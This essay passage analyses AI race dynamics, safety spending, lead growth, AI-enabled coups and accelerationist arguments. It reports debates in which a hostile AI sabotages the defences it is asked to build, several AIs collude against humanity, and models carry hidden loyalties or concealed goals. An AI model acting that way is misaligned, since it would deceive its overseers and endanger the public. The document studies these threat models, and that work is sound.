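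In September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Each promised internal safety controls, a team to make sure those controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Competitors can evidently agree to spend more on protection when they all do it. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of AI development.

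The most useful figure would be safety spending as a share of each company's total spending, measured the same way over several years. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but gives no number. The 5% of computing power that goes to safety in Gan's model is an assumption. Without comparable figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the share has fallen as competition has grown. Even a rising share could be too small if the danger were rising faster.

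### Customers, liability and competition on safety

Some protection pays for itself. A travel agency whose chatbot gives customers false legal advice loses business, so it has a reason to pay for a more reliable one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several such firms that all buy access to one company's AI model. It finds that competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents takes sales from the others.

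The wish to take business from rivals makes companies develop AI faster in Gan's model and more safely in Tsoy's. Competition can therefore have either effect, depending on whether buyers reward speed or reliability.

Tsoy's result is less reassuring about the companies that build frontier models, which may invest too little in protection because their customers keep part of the benefit. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency will pay to avoid embarrassing mistakes, but it has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen.

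Legal liability could make developers pay for harm to outsiders. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a company that races alone expects 64. If it also had to pay 75 in damages after a disaster, which has a 20% chance of happening, it would expect 49, less than the 50 it gets from mutual restraint. The prisoner's dilemma would then become an assurance game.

This works only if a court can trace the harm to the company and the company can pay. Both are plausible for a faulty product that injures a known customer, but much less so for a pandemic that began with advice from an unidentified model. A catastrophe could also cost more than the developer is worth. One of the experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that developers form a mutual insurance company, which they would own together and use to police one another. Each company would then have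 a financial reason to watch the others, but the insurer would still need enough money to cover a catastrophe.

Amodei has long hoped for what he calls a "race to the top", in which one company shows that careful development can succeed commercially and others compete with it on safety. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, which is some evidence that good practices spread. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence that such measures work in the long term. Companies can also compete on safety only as far as customers, staff or governments can tell which companies are safer.

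Even a successful race to the top might reduce the danger less than expected. In Gan's model, greater safety gives companies less reason to slow down, so they race faster. If every company raises its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the share that goes to research also rises, from 50% to 75%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, whereas it would be 4% if a common rule also governed their speed. Amodei conceded in his own call for pacing that investing in prevention was not enough.

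## Whether speed favours a single dominant actor

The models of racing assume that coming first is worth a great deal. For AI, that would be true if a small lead tended to grow until nobody could challenge the leader. Premise 4 is that speed has this effect.

### How a lead grows

As Vitalik Buterin told 80,000 Hours, the ratio between two developers stays the same if their AI grows exponentially at the same rate. This holds however high the rate is, so if both go from doubling every year to doubling every month, neither gains on the other.

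If greater capability also raises the growth rate, the ratio of the leader's capability to a follower's increases. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses a simple equation for national economies in which an economy's growth rate is *k* times its size. A quantity that grows this way from *Y*₀ reaches *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*) after *t* years. If *k* is 1 and the leading AI developer starts with a capability of one third, its capability after *t* years is 1/(3 − *t*), and that of a follower six months behind is 1/(3.5 − *t*).

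| Years | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 2.9 | 10.00 | 1.67 | 6 |

In this example, the follower does exactly what the leader did, six months later, and still falls from near parity to one sixth of the leader's capability.

The equation gives infinite capability after three years, so it must fail before then. Suppose growth stops at 100 because of some physical limit. The leader reaches 100 after 2.99 years, when the follower is at just under 2. The follower catches up six months later. The leader is more than ten times as capable as the follower for about five and a half months in total, and whether it comes to dominate depends on what it can do in that time.

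Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as the discovery of nanotechnology or of a way to multiply computing power by 100, that could let whoever makes it first take over everything. Because a laggard could make the discovery, a leap makes a single winner more likely without making it likely that the leader wins.

Faster progress can increase the ratio of the leader's capability to a follower's even when growth is steadily exponential, if followers copy the leader after a fixed delay. A follower six months behind has about 70% of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but only 25% if it doubles every three months.

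### Acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on staffing, computing power and the performance of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

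On the main measure, an index that combines many benchmark scores, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

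METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. It is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that Dario Amodei published his appeal for slower development during the assessment. His company was then moving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

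If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If those two inputs matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises the figure to around ten.

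This estimate is very rough, though Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about 12. Cotra is more concerned that better models would speed up researchers further, helping them build still better models sooner. A simple extrapolation of that loop leads to superintelligence within a year.

A doubled growth rate could be the start of such a loop, which requires the rate to keep rising, or a one-off move to a higher steady rate. The two would look the same after only a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the length of coding tasks that AI models can complete, has the same ambiguity. The doubling time for task length fell from about seven months to about three and a half, but one of the analysis's projections has it returning to seven by the end of 2026. Coding may also not be typical, because AI companies concentrate on it more than on any other skill.

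In *METR's review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. A company may therefore have trouble recognising the start of a feedback loop even in its own data.

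### Followers who keep up

METR's assessment covers one company, but premise 4 is about the gap between companies. So far there is little sign that the gap is widening. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in internet cryptography and announced them together. The best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones when Bengio and colleagues compared them.

Revenue also fits premise 4 badly. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. This apparent faster-than-exponential growth came largely from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year while the larger OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. If leads widened with speed, OpenAI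 should have pulled further ahead, but Anthropic was catching up. Revenue is, however, only a loose measure of capability.

A stable gap in months is weaker evidence than it seems that no developer is pulling ahead. In the worked example, the follower stays exactly six months behind while the leader's advantage grows from 1.17 to 6. A developer could also pull ahead by keeping its best models for its own research while its public models stayed level with everyone else's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when one counts its unreleased models.

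The strongest reason to doubt premise 4 is that followers can often copy the leader's discoveries with much less effort than it took to make them. Forethought gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer. OpenAI's announcement included a graph of performance against computing power used, and the graph alone made such systems far easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Followers can also train their models on the answers of any model whose owner sells access to it.

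A leader can try to prevent copying. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Copying may also become harder once AI systems do most of the research, because fewer people would know anything worth leaking.

Trade is a further obstacle for countries. If the rest of the world trades freely, it grows as one large economy, so a country with a quarter of world output cannot outgrow it even when growth is self-reinforcing. Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to do so. It thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share through AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution.

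Even then, the leader would have to keep its technology at home, which would mean giving up sales. Competing American companies would all want contracts for their AI to direct German workers in German factories, because they would earn more that way, but many of the new robots would then be in Germany. Forethought therefore expects a single country to outgrow the rest only if its government makes a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. An alliance might do so to get ahead of authoritarian rivals, and American export controls on AI chips are already a step in that direction. Forethought considers it less likely, but "strikingly plausible", that a single company could outgrow the world.

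Premise 4 is therefore too strong. Speed favours a dominant actor if gains in capability speed up further gains and the leader can keep its discoveries from spreading. The evidence from Anthropic somewhat supports the first condition. Leaders' discoveries have mostly spread so far, but companies and governments now have stronger reasons to try to contain them.

### Why a distant leader endangers everyone else

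In his reply to the *AI 2027* scenario, Buterin argued that defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". The clean air and rapid testing he hopes for could protect a population against a hostile AI only if local authorities, not all of them under the AI's control, ran physical security; if the AI could not break into all their systems at once; and if it could not control information so completely that nobody saw a need for defence.

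All three are easier to meet if somebody else has AI that is nearly as good. A person facing an AI of superhuman persuasiveness would have little chance of resisting it alone, but might resist with the help of a slightly weaker AI that checked the stronger one's claims. If the second-best AI is years behind, it can't check those claims.

Buterin concluded that dominance by one company is a source of risk, because nobody else would have the means to resist if its AI or its leaders turned out to be hostile. He therefore did not count a large lead as a safety margin, although people who want a careful company to win the race hope it would give that company time to be careful. He thought dominance especially likely to go wrong if governments tied the leading AI closely to their armed forces. He wanted capable AI to be widely available so that others could resist, though he did not think publishing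 models justified speeding up frontier development.

### Who would build the defences

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, agreed with Buterin that building a single AI hegemon should not be treated as the only way forward, but disagreed that anyone else would be able to resist one. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain wrongly believes that its superhuman AI is loyal. Buterin had assumed that a rival's AI would install the sensors and filters. Kokotajlo replied under Buterin's post that by then OpenBrain would have merged with its rivals or driven them out of business with better products, so the only AI able to design the defences would be the one that people needed protection from.

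Another researcher, Abram Demski, similarly objected that if the best AIs were all in one coalition and some defence threatened their plans, they could fail to invent it or supply a poor version. Demski doubted that more competition would solve this. Even hundreds of AI companies would train their models with similar methods and data, so the models might share the same faults.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thought that OpenBrain might notice such sabotage. Its employees would not want to die, so they could ask the AI for its 50 best ideas for defensive technology and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts proposed an excellent idea that the AI had not, the company would have grounds to suspect the AI of holding back and could train it not to.

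Kokotajlo expected the AI to fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect only those that would stop it. Some employees would be suspicious, but they would not persuade the rest. He compared them to members of the public who worry about OpenAI's power today. OpenAI could be pioneering rules to limit that power, and few people treat its failure to do so as proof of bad intentions.

Lukas Finnveden, one of Davidson's co-authors, thought the comparison depended on how many people applied the pressure. A few non-profits would have little effect on OpenAI, but the government and most of civil society together would have a substantial one. He thought a company whose whole staff demanded defensive technology from its AI would be more like the second case. Kokotajlo accepted this, and said he had imagined leaders who trusted the AI and a few junior employees who did not. The remaining disagreement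 was about whether the people in charge would be suspicious enough. Racing makes that less likely, because a company loses time when it stops to investigate.

They also disagreed about how much harm a short lead could do. Kokotajlo feared that friendly AIs six months behind a hostile one would lose. He would have been more hopeful with several American companies within three months of the frontier, but he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than that. Davidson replied that a physical takeover would take years, so a delay of six months seemed tolerable.

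In the example where growth stops at 100, Davidson's view implies that the leader loses its tenfold advantage long before it can build enough factories and robots to use it. Kokotajlo worries that the leader would spend those months making sure nobody caught up. Buying or sabotaging a rival takes much less time than building an army. Davidson's reply is therefore more reassuring about conquest by force than about a leader using politics, business or hacking to stay ahead.

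Having several developers may not help if all their AIs are hostile. Finnveden pointed out that such AIs would have a motive to overthrow humanity together and share the gains. Davidson asked why they would make deals only with one another. A single AI that sided with people could expose the rest, and people could offer it payment under laws they intended to keep. AIs plotting to break the law would have more trouble trusting one another's promises.

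Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, objected that people could neither verify nor enforce a deal with a superintelligence. Finnveden thought offers were worth trying, but even if good offers would work, he put the chance that people would make good enough ones below 50%. Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to strike useful deals, but that people might not be. Neither side had evidence about how such systems would behave, and both reasoned from analogies with human politics. Finnveden's point still limits Buterin's argument, because a balance of power among AIs protects people only if at least one capable AI is on their side.

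### Domination by people

Even if an AI is obedient, its owner may want to dominate. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. They list takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI, and making AI do what its owners want would not remove the first danger.

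*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to seize a country. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse to join a coup, with AI systems that obey only that leader, perhaps starting with military robots. Strikes and civil disobedience would then be much less effective, because AI could do the strikers' work.

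The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might instruct its AI researchers to give the next generation of models a hidden loyalty, which each generation would pass on to the one after. An army that later bought robots running on those models might test them thoroughly and find nothing. Researchers have built language models that conceal a goal until they get a chance to act on it, though only as demonstrations.

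A few people might instead keep the most capable AI for themselves. This is the danger that depends most directly on premise 4. Once AI is better than people at AI research, the leading project could pull far ahead of its rivals, and a handful of executives or officials might restrict access on security grounds. Millions of expert AI workers could then help them plan a coup, design weapons or break into the army's systems. They might not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

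Some of these plans do not look like a traditional coup. Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview with Davidson covers three different cases, in which someone subverts existing armed forces, a private group builds its own forces, or an elected leader uses AI to dismantle checks and balances.

Davidson and his co-authors think the risk is significantly higher if only one project develops frontier AI, but still serious with several equally capable companies. A president with a loyal robot army would not need a lead over anybody. Premise 4 therefore matters less for domination within a country than for whether the new ruler could go on to dominate other countries, which would require technology those countries could not match.

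Racing also adds to the danger within a country. Armed forces would normally be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but fear of a rival could lead them to adopt such weapons before they had adequate safeguards. This is premise 3 applied to governments. The whole argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, so it is a forecast about institutions and has not had a real test.

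### How slowing down can concentrate power

Many people who dislike the idea of a dominant actor also distrust proposals to slow AI down, because somebody has to enforce them. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that central control is attractive because there would be fewer reckless races and someone could switch off a dangerous system. But an organisation strong enough to do this might become a "Big Brother from which there is no escape". People who would trust their own government with such power might feel differently if a random major government got it.

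Surveillance has already made repression easier. Buterin described how the Russian authorities sometimes let a protest go ahead, identify the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and visit them at home days or weeks later. A surveillance system built to find forbidden AI projects could also be used to find political opponents.

Licensing can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety tests more easily than new ones, so licensing may protect the companies that already lead. The effect depends on whom the rules hold back. At year 2.5 in the worked example, the leader has a capability of 2 and the follower has 1. If a rule then stops only the leader, the follower draws level within six months. If it stops only the follower, the leader is ten times as capable as the follower by year 2.9, compared with six times without the rule.

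A single national project would end the race between companies inside a country, but it would also remove the rivals that might keep its leaders in check. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to design any central project so that its leaders could not use it for a coup. In the discussion of *AI 2027*, Davidson also argued against a single project because it was possible that only one laboratory would make its AI trustworthy. One success among several laboratories might be enough, but if a single project failed, there would be no other laboratory to rely on.

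Global surveillance is the most extreme proposal. Some people fear that a future technology will let almost anyone cause a catastrophe, and conclude that only a dominant power watching everybody could prevent one. Buterin objected that this is unworkable in a world of rival states, and that a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system and turn it against the public. He preferred to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", meaning that societies should make themselves harder to hurt. Kokotajlo replied that this is not always possible. He argued that societies catch murderers because giving everyone body armour would be impractical, and he thought superintelligence was a similar case.

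Buterin was still open to slowing down. He suggested a treaty on the most advanced hardware, which would restrain both leaders and followers without surveillance of the whole population. He worried most that armed forces would demand an exemption. Civilian AI would then stall while military AI advanced in secret, and the treaty would help create the dominant actor it was meant to prevent.

Kokotajlo also wanted international regulation. He accepted that this meant "one hegemon" in a sense, but only in the way that the United Nations Security Council is one. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, replied that the comparison showed the difficulty, because China and the United States, the two countries such a regime would most need to restrain, can each veto the Council's resolutions.

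## The argument that faster progress brings protection sooner

A treaty that slows AI down also delays whatever protection AI would have brought. Accelerationists think the harm from that delay usually outweighs the benefit of slowing down. They make four arguments for going faster, and someone could accept one and reject the rest.

### Delay costs lives

Andreessen wrote that if someone holds AI back, the deaths it would have prevented are "a form of murder". His example of misplaced caution is nuclear power. He blames the shortage of reactors on the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a technology must be held back until its makers have shown it to be safe, and calls that perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. Such losses are easy to overlook because nobody investigates a death that an unbuilt machine would have prevented, whereas a death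 caused by a faulty machine usually leads to an inquiry.

Some of AI's medical benefits are already measurable. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) describes a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, though chance could explain that difference.

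However, the trial recruited these women in 2021 and 2022, and its software only reads scans. Screening, follow-up and analysis took most of the time since then, and a better chatbot would not have shortened them. In Fortune (2023), a reviewer of Andreessen's manifesto asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end. The trial is a good reason to adopt medical software faster, but it provides little evidence on racing to build frontier models.

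Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, addresses frontier development directly, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive will die eventually, and a superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. If, for example, a person has 40 years left without superintelligence and would have 1,000 years with it, building it would give them an average of 100 years even if it had a 90% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom's own models also account for safety research during a delay, discounting of the future and differences in quality of life, and they still suggest that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

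This conclusion depends on counting only people alive today, which gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent. Bostrom acknowledges in the version of the paper he posted online that he left this out and that it matters for the best timeline overall. The conclusion also depends on superintelligence making lives very long. If it gave a person 80 years instead of 1,000, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 96% to 50%.

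A surgical patient can also refuse the operation, but people who object to the AI race can't opt out of it. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he is one of the people whom faster progress is supposed to benefit according to Bostrom's calculation, but he thinks the race reduces his chance of reaching 65.

Prosperity alone is a much weaker reason to take such risks. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year, that it carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, and that society can stop using it at any time. At today's income, he values a year of life at about six times annual consumption. If this multiple rises with the logarithm of consumption, each year of AI adds 0.1 to it but puts 1% of it at risk. People should therefore stop when the multiple reaches 10, after 40 years. If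 they survive, they are about 55 times as rich, but the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If extra wealth loses its value faster, which is another common assumption, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI also lengthens their lives. For example, someone who has a 1% chance of dying each year and discounts the future at 1% a year can look forward to the equivalent of 50 years (1/0.02). If AI halved that chance of dying, the figure would rise to about 67 (1/0.015), which would justify accepting up to a 25% chance of extinction. This version of the accelerationist case therefore depends mostly on what advanced AI would do for health, which nobody yet knows.

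### Defence needs the same progress

Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including the problems that technology creates. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* adds a reason to expect these solutions to appear without a plan. It cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. By analogy, it argues, a market where many people try different things should adapt faster than a regulator, whose picture of society is always too simple.

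The analogy is weaker for safety. Natural selection removes the unfit, and markets do something similar when a company's mistakes cost it money. But if the harm falls on outsiders, the company may prosper and others may copy it. A large enough disaster would also leave nobody to learn from it. Nor does e/acc promise to protect people in particular. The *Notes* profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", so the process they favour could succeed by their standards even if machines replaced humanity.

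Two results from 2026 are better evidence that rapid progress helps defenders. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude models wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Developers usually look for crashes with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs. A proof can cover every input up to a certain size, including those no test would try. Such proofs used to be rare because they took so much expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of one operating system, took 20 person-years.

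The guarantees are narrower than "free of bugs". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a simplified model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip. Most servers and phones use other kinds of chip. A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing, such as showing one patient another patient's records.

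The other result concerns HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is authentic. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that significantly weakens it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, the attack cut HAWK's key strength in half after 60 hours of work by the Mythos model, at a cost of about $100,000. Halving key strength reduces an attacker's work by far more than half, because breaking a 128-bit scheme takes about 2^128 steps and breaking a 64-bit one takes about 2^64, some 18 billion billion times fewer.

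HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). Nobody had deployed it, so there was nothing to patch. If the flaw had been found ten years later, banks and governments might have had to replace HAWK everywhere while attackers were exploiting the flaw.

This is one of the best examples for accelerationists, but it depended on defenders having the model first and using it before HAWK was in service. The same kind of skill created urgent work when Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. Anthropic wants proofs because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so some of the new protection only offsets a danger that the same progress created. The backlog of unpatched flaws also shows that finding a flaw may be easier than patching it.

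Accelerationists can fairly reply that without rapid progress nobody would have had Mythos in 2026, but attackers would also have had no prospect of an equivalent. Defenders gain from having a strong model before attackers do, and a race shortens that head start if it brings rivals and open-weight developers close behind the leader.

### Growth shortens a dangerous period

The argument from growth is meant to persuade even people who care only about avoiding catastrophe. It relies on a distinction between state risk and transition risk. State risk is the danger per year of remaining in some condition, such as a world with nuclear weapons. Transition risk is the danger of a particular step, such as building the first superintelligence, however long people wait before taking it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* attributes the term "transition risk" to the philosopher Toby Ord; Bostrom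 had called it "step risk".

Waiting adds state risk but gives people time to reduce transition risk. Suppose state risk is 0.2% a year, transition risk is 10%, and safely building superintelligence would end the state risk. Building it now gives people a 90% chance of survival. If they wait ten years, they have a 98% chance of surviving until then (0.998^10). Waiting therefore improves their overall chance of survival only if 0.98 × (1 − *q*) is greater than 0.9, where *q* is the transition risk after ten years of safety research, so *q* must be below about 8.2%.

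The same calculation with other starting points gives these thresholds for a ten-year delay:

| Transition risk now | State risk 0.1% a year | State risk 0.2% a year | State risk 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | below 1.0% | below 0.02% | never pays |
| 10% | below 9.1% | below 8.2% | below 0.5% |
| 30% | below 29.3% | below 28.6% | below 22.6% |

People who think superintelligence is very dangerous will find most of these thresholds easy to meet. In the original example, removing less than a fifth of the transition risk would be enough to justify ten years of research. People who put the transition risk at 2% should rarely want to wait. Bostrom's way of counting also raises the state risk, because it treats ordinary deaths that superintelligence could have prevented as harm from delay. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. With that as the state risk, a ten-year delay would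 have to cut a 10% transition risk to about 3% to be justified.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* speculatively concludes that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent. Selfish actors who value their own survival might accept more, so giving them better safety techniques would not always reduce the overall danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply similar reasoning to technology as a whole. Their hazard rate is the risk of existential catastrophe per period, which changes as technology advances. Faster growth reduces the time spent at each level of technology. If a dangerous stage lasts 50 years with a hazard rate of 0.2% a year, the total risk is 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk falls to 4.9%. Even if the faster pace raised the hazard rate to 0.3%, the total would be 7.2%.

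The other effect works through wealth. As people get richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less to them and they have a better future to lose, as another 2024 version of the paper explains. They therefore become willing to give up more for safety. A simple hazard function shows when this is enough to reduce the risk:

*δ* = *kA*^*α* × *x*^*β*

Here *δ* is the hazard rate, *k* is a constant, *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that society keeps, so that people consume *A* × *x* and sacrifice the rest for safety. A poor society keeps everything (*x* = 1), and its hazard rate rises with technology. A rich one chooses a lower *x*. If society chooses *x* optimally, the hazard rate eventually falls as technology advances, provided that sacrifice reduces risk more strongly than technology raises it (*β* > *α*) and the value of extra consumption falls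 faster than it does under logarithmic utility.

For example, let *α* be 1 and *β* be 2, and suppose the value of an extra unit of consumption is inversely proportional to the square of consumption. When technology is eight times as productive, a society that places the same value on survival keeps a quarter of its earlier share for consumption. People still consume twice as much, and the hazard rate halves (8 × 1/16). Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall in risk an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after an economic theory that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Faster growth brings the safer part of the curve sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarises a 2020 version in which inventors choose between conventional and safety technology, and acceleration again raises the danger per year but reduces the number of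 dangerous years.

This does not imply that faster is always safer. In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner report that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. For a rough calculation of the safest speed, let *v* be the speed of progress relative to today's, *a* the total state risk at today's speed, and *b* the total risk from haste, such as skipped tests, at today's speed. If doubling the speed halves the state risk and doubles the risk from haste, the total is about *a*/*v* + *bv*, which is lowest when *v* = √(*a*/*b*). Nobody has measured *a* or *b*, but if *a* were 10% and *b* were 2.5%, the safest speed would be twice today's, which would cut the total risk from 12.5% to 10%. If the two figures were swapped, the safest speed would be half today's.

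A more basic weakness of the wealth effect is that it depends on somebody choosing safety on behalf of everyone. In a 2019 forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a critic objected that fear of a rival can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich people are. This objection again concerns premise 3. Two rich countries in an arms race may each want more safety without spending more on it.

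The 2024 paper also considers a "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which all kinds of technology speed up together. An AI race speeds up some things much more than others, and at least for now it does little to get air filters into schools or patches onto a clinic's computers.

Faster progress can lead to a safer period only if someone reduces the risk as technology advances. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world run by AI that doesn't try to prevent human extinction. In one version, the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. Extinction is then certain eventually, and faster growth brings it sooner. Quadrupling the growth rate halves humanity's expected survival time. This model and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's differ mainly in their assumptions about who would be in charge, which growth theory can't settle.

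### A pause lets hardware and ideas accumulate

Another argument for speed is that sudden leaps in AI are dangerous and pausing makes them more likely. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) said many at the company thought it would be safest if artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that is generally as capable as people, arrived early and much stronger systems followed gradually, in a slow "takeoff". An early arrival would leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly put to use. A slow takeoff would give researchers time to learn from real systems and society time to adapt.

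In *AI pause will likely backfire*, also from 2023, Nora Belrose expected work on controlling AI to enter a "winter" during a pause. Plausible but false theories would become orthodoxy because researchers would have no new systems to test them on. When the pause ended, developers would make rapid, discontinuous improvements while safety research was in poor shape.

In the earlier example, four new harmful capabilities appear each year and each goes unanswered for six months, so two are unanswered at a time. If a three-year pause ends in a jump, with developers catching up in one year, the 12 delayed capabilities appear in that year along with the usual four, and eight are unanswered at a time. Total exposure over the four years is the same with or without the pause, because 16 capabilities each go unanswered for six months. The pause does harm if eight threats at once overwhelm the people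 who have to respond, but it does good if they spend the three years preparing and can then respond to each threat in less than six months.

The size of the jump would depend on what the pause covered. If it covered only the largest training runs, chips and algorithms would keep improving, and developers could use the gains as soon as it ended. If it covered most AI research, mainly hardware would improve, and chipmakers would build fewer factories once they expected fewer orders. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* accepts that a moratorium on large training runs directly adds to the overhang, but concedes that longer timelines might bring safety gains that outweigh the benefit of a slower takeoff.

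Hardware growth also limits what a partial slowdown can achieve. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for how much a milestone is delayed when developers put a smaller share of their resources into research. Suppose those resources double every year, progress is proportional to research spending, and developers halve the research share. A milestone that was three years away then arrives after 3.9 years. The delay never exceeds a year, however distant the milestone, because one more doubling of resources makes up for the halved share. This supports the accelerationists' suspicion of half-measures, though a year could be very useful for installing patches.

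Racing can build up an overhang too. Companies trying to win buy as many chips as they can, which adds to the hardware available when somebody discovers a better algorithm. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic happened without any pause, so continued progress does not rule out the kind of feedback that could produce a fast takeoff.

OpenAI's position has changed since 2023. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July Sam Altman said he had discussed a "need" to slow down. On 3 September he said that OpenAI would probably be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety", according to The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI*. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his colleague Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring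 well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after Amodei called for pacing on 12 September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. He accepted that the shift would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

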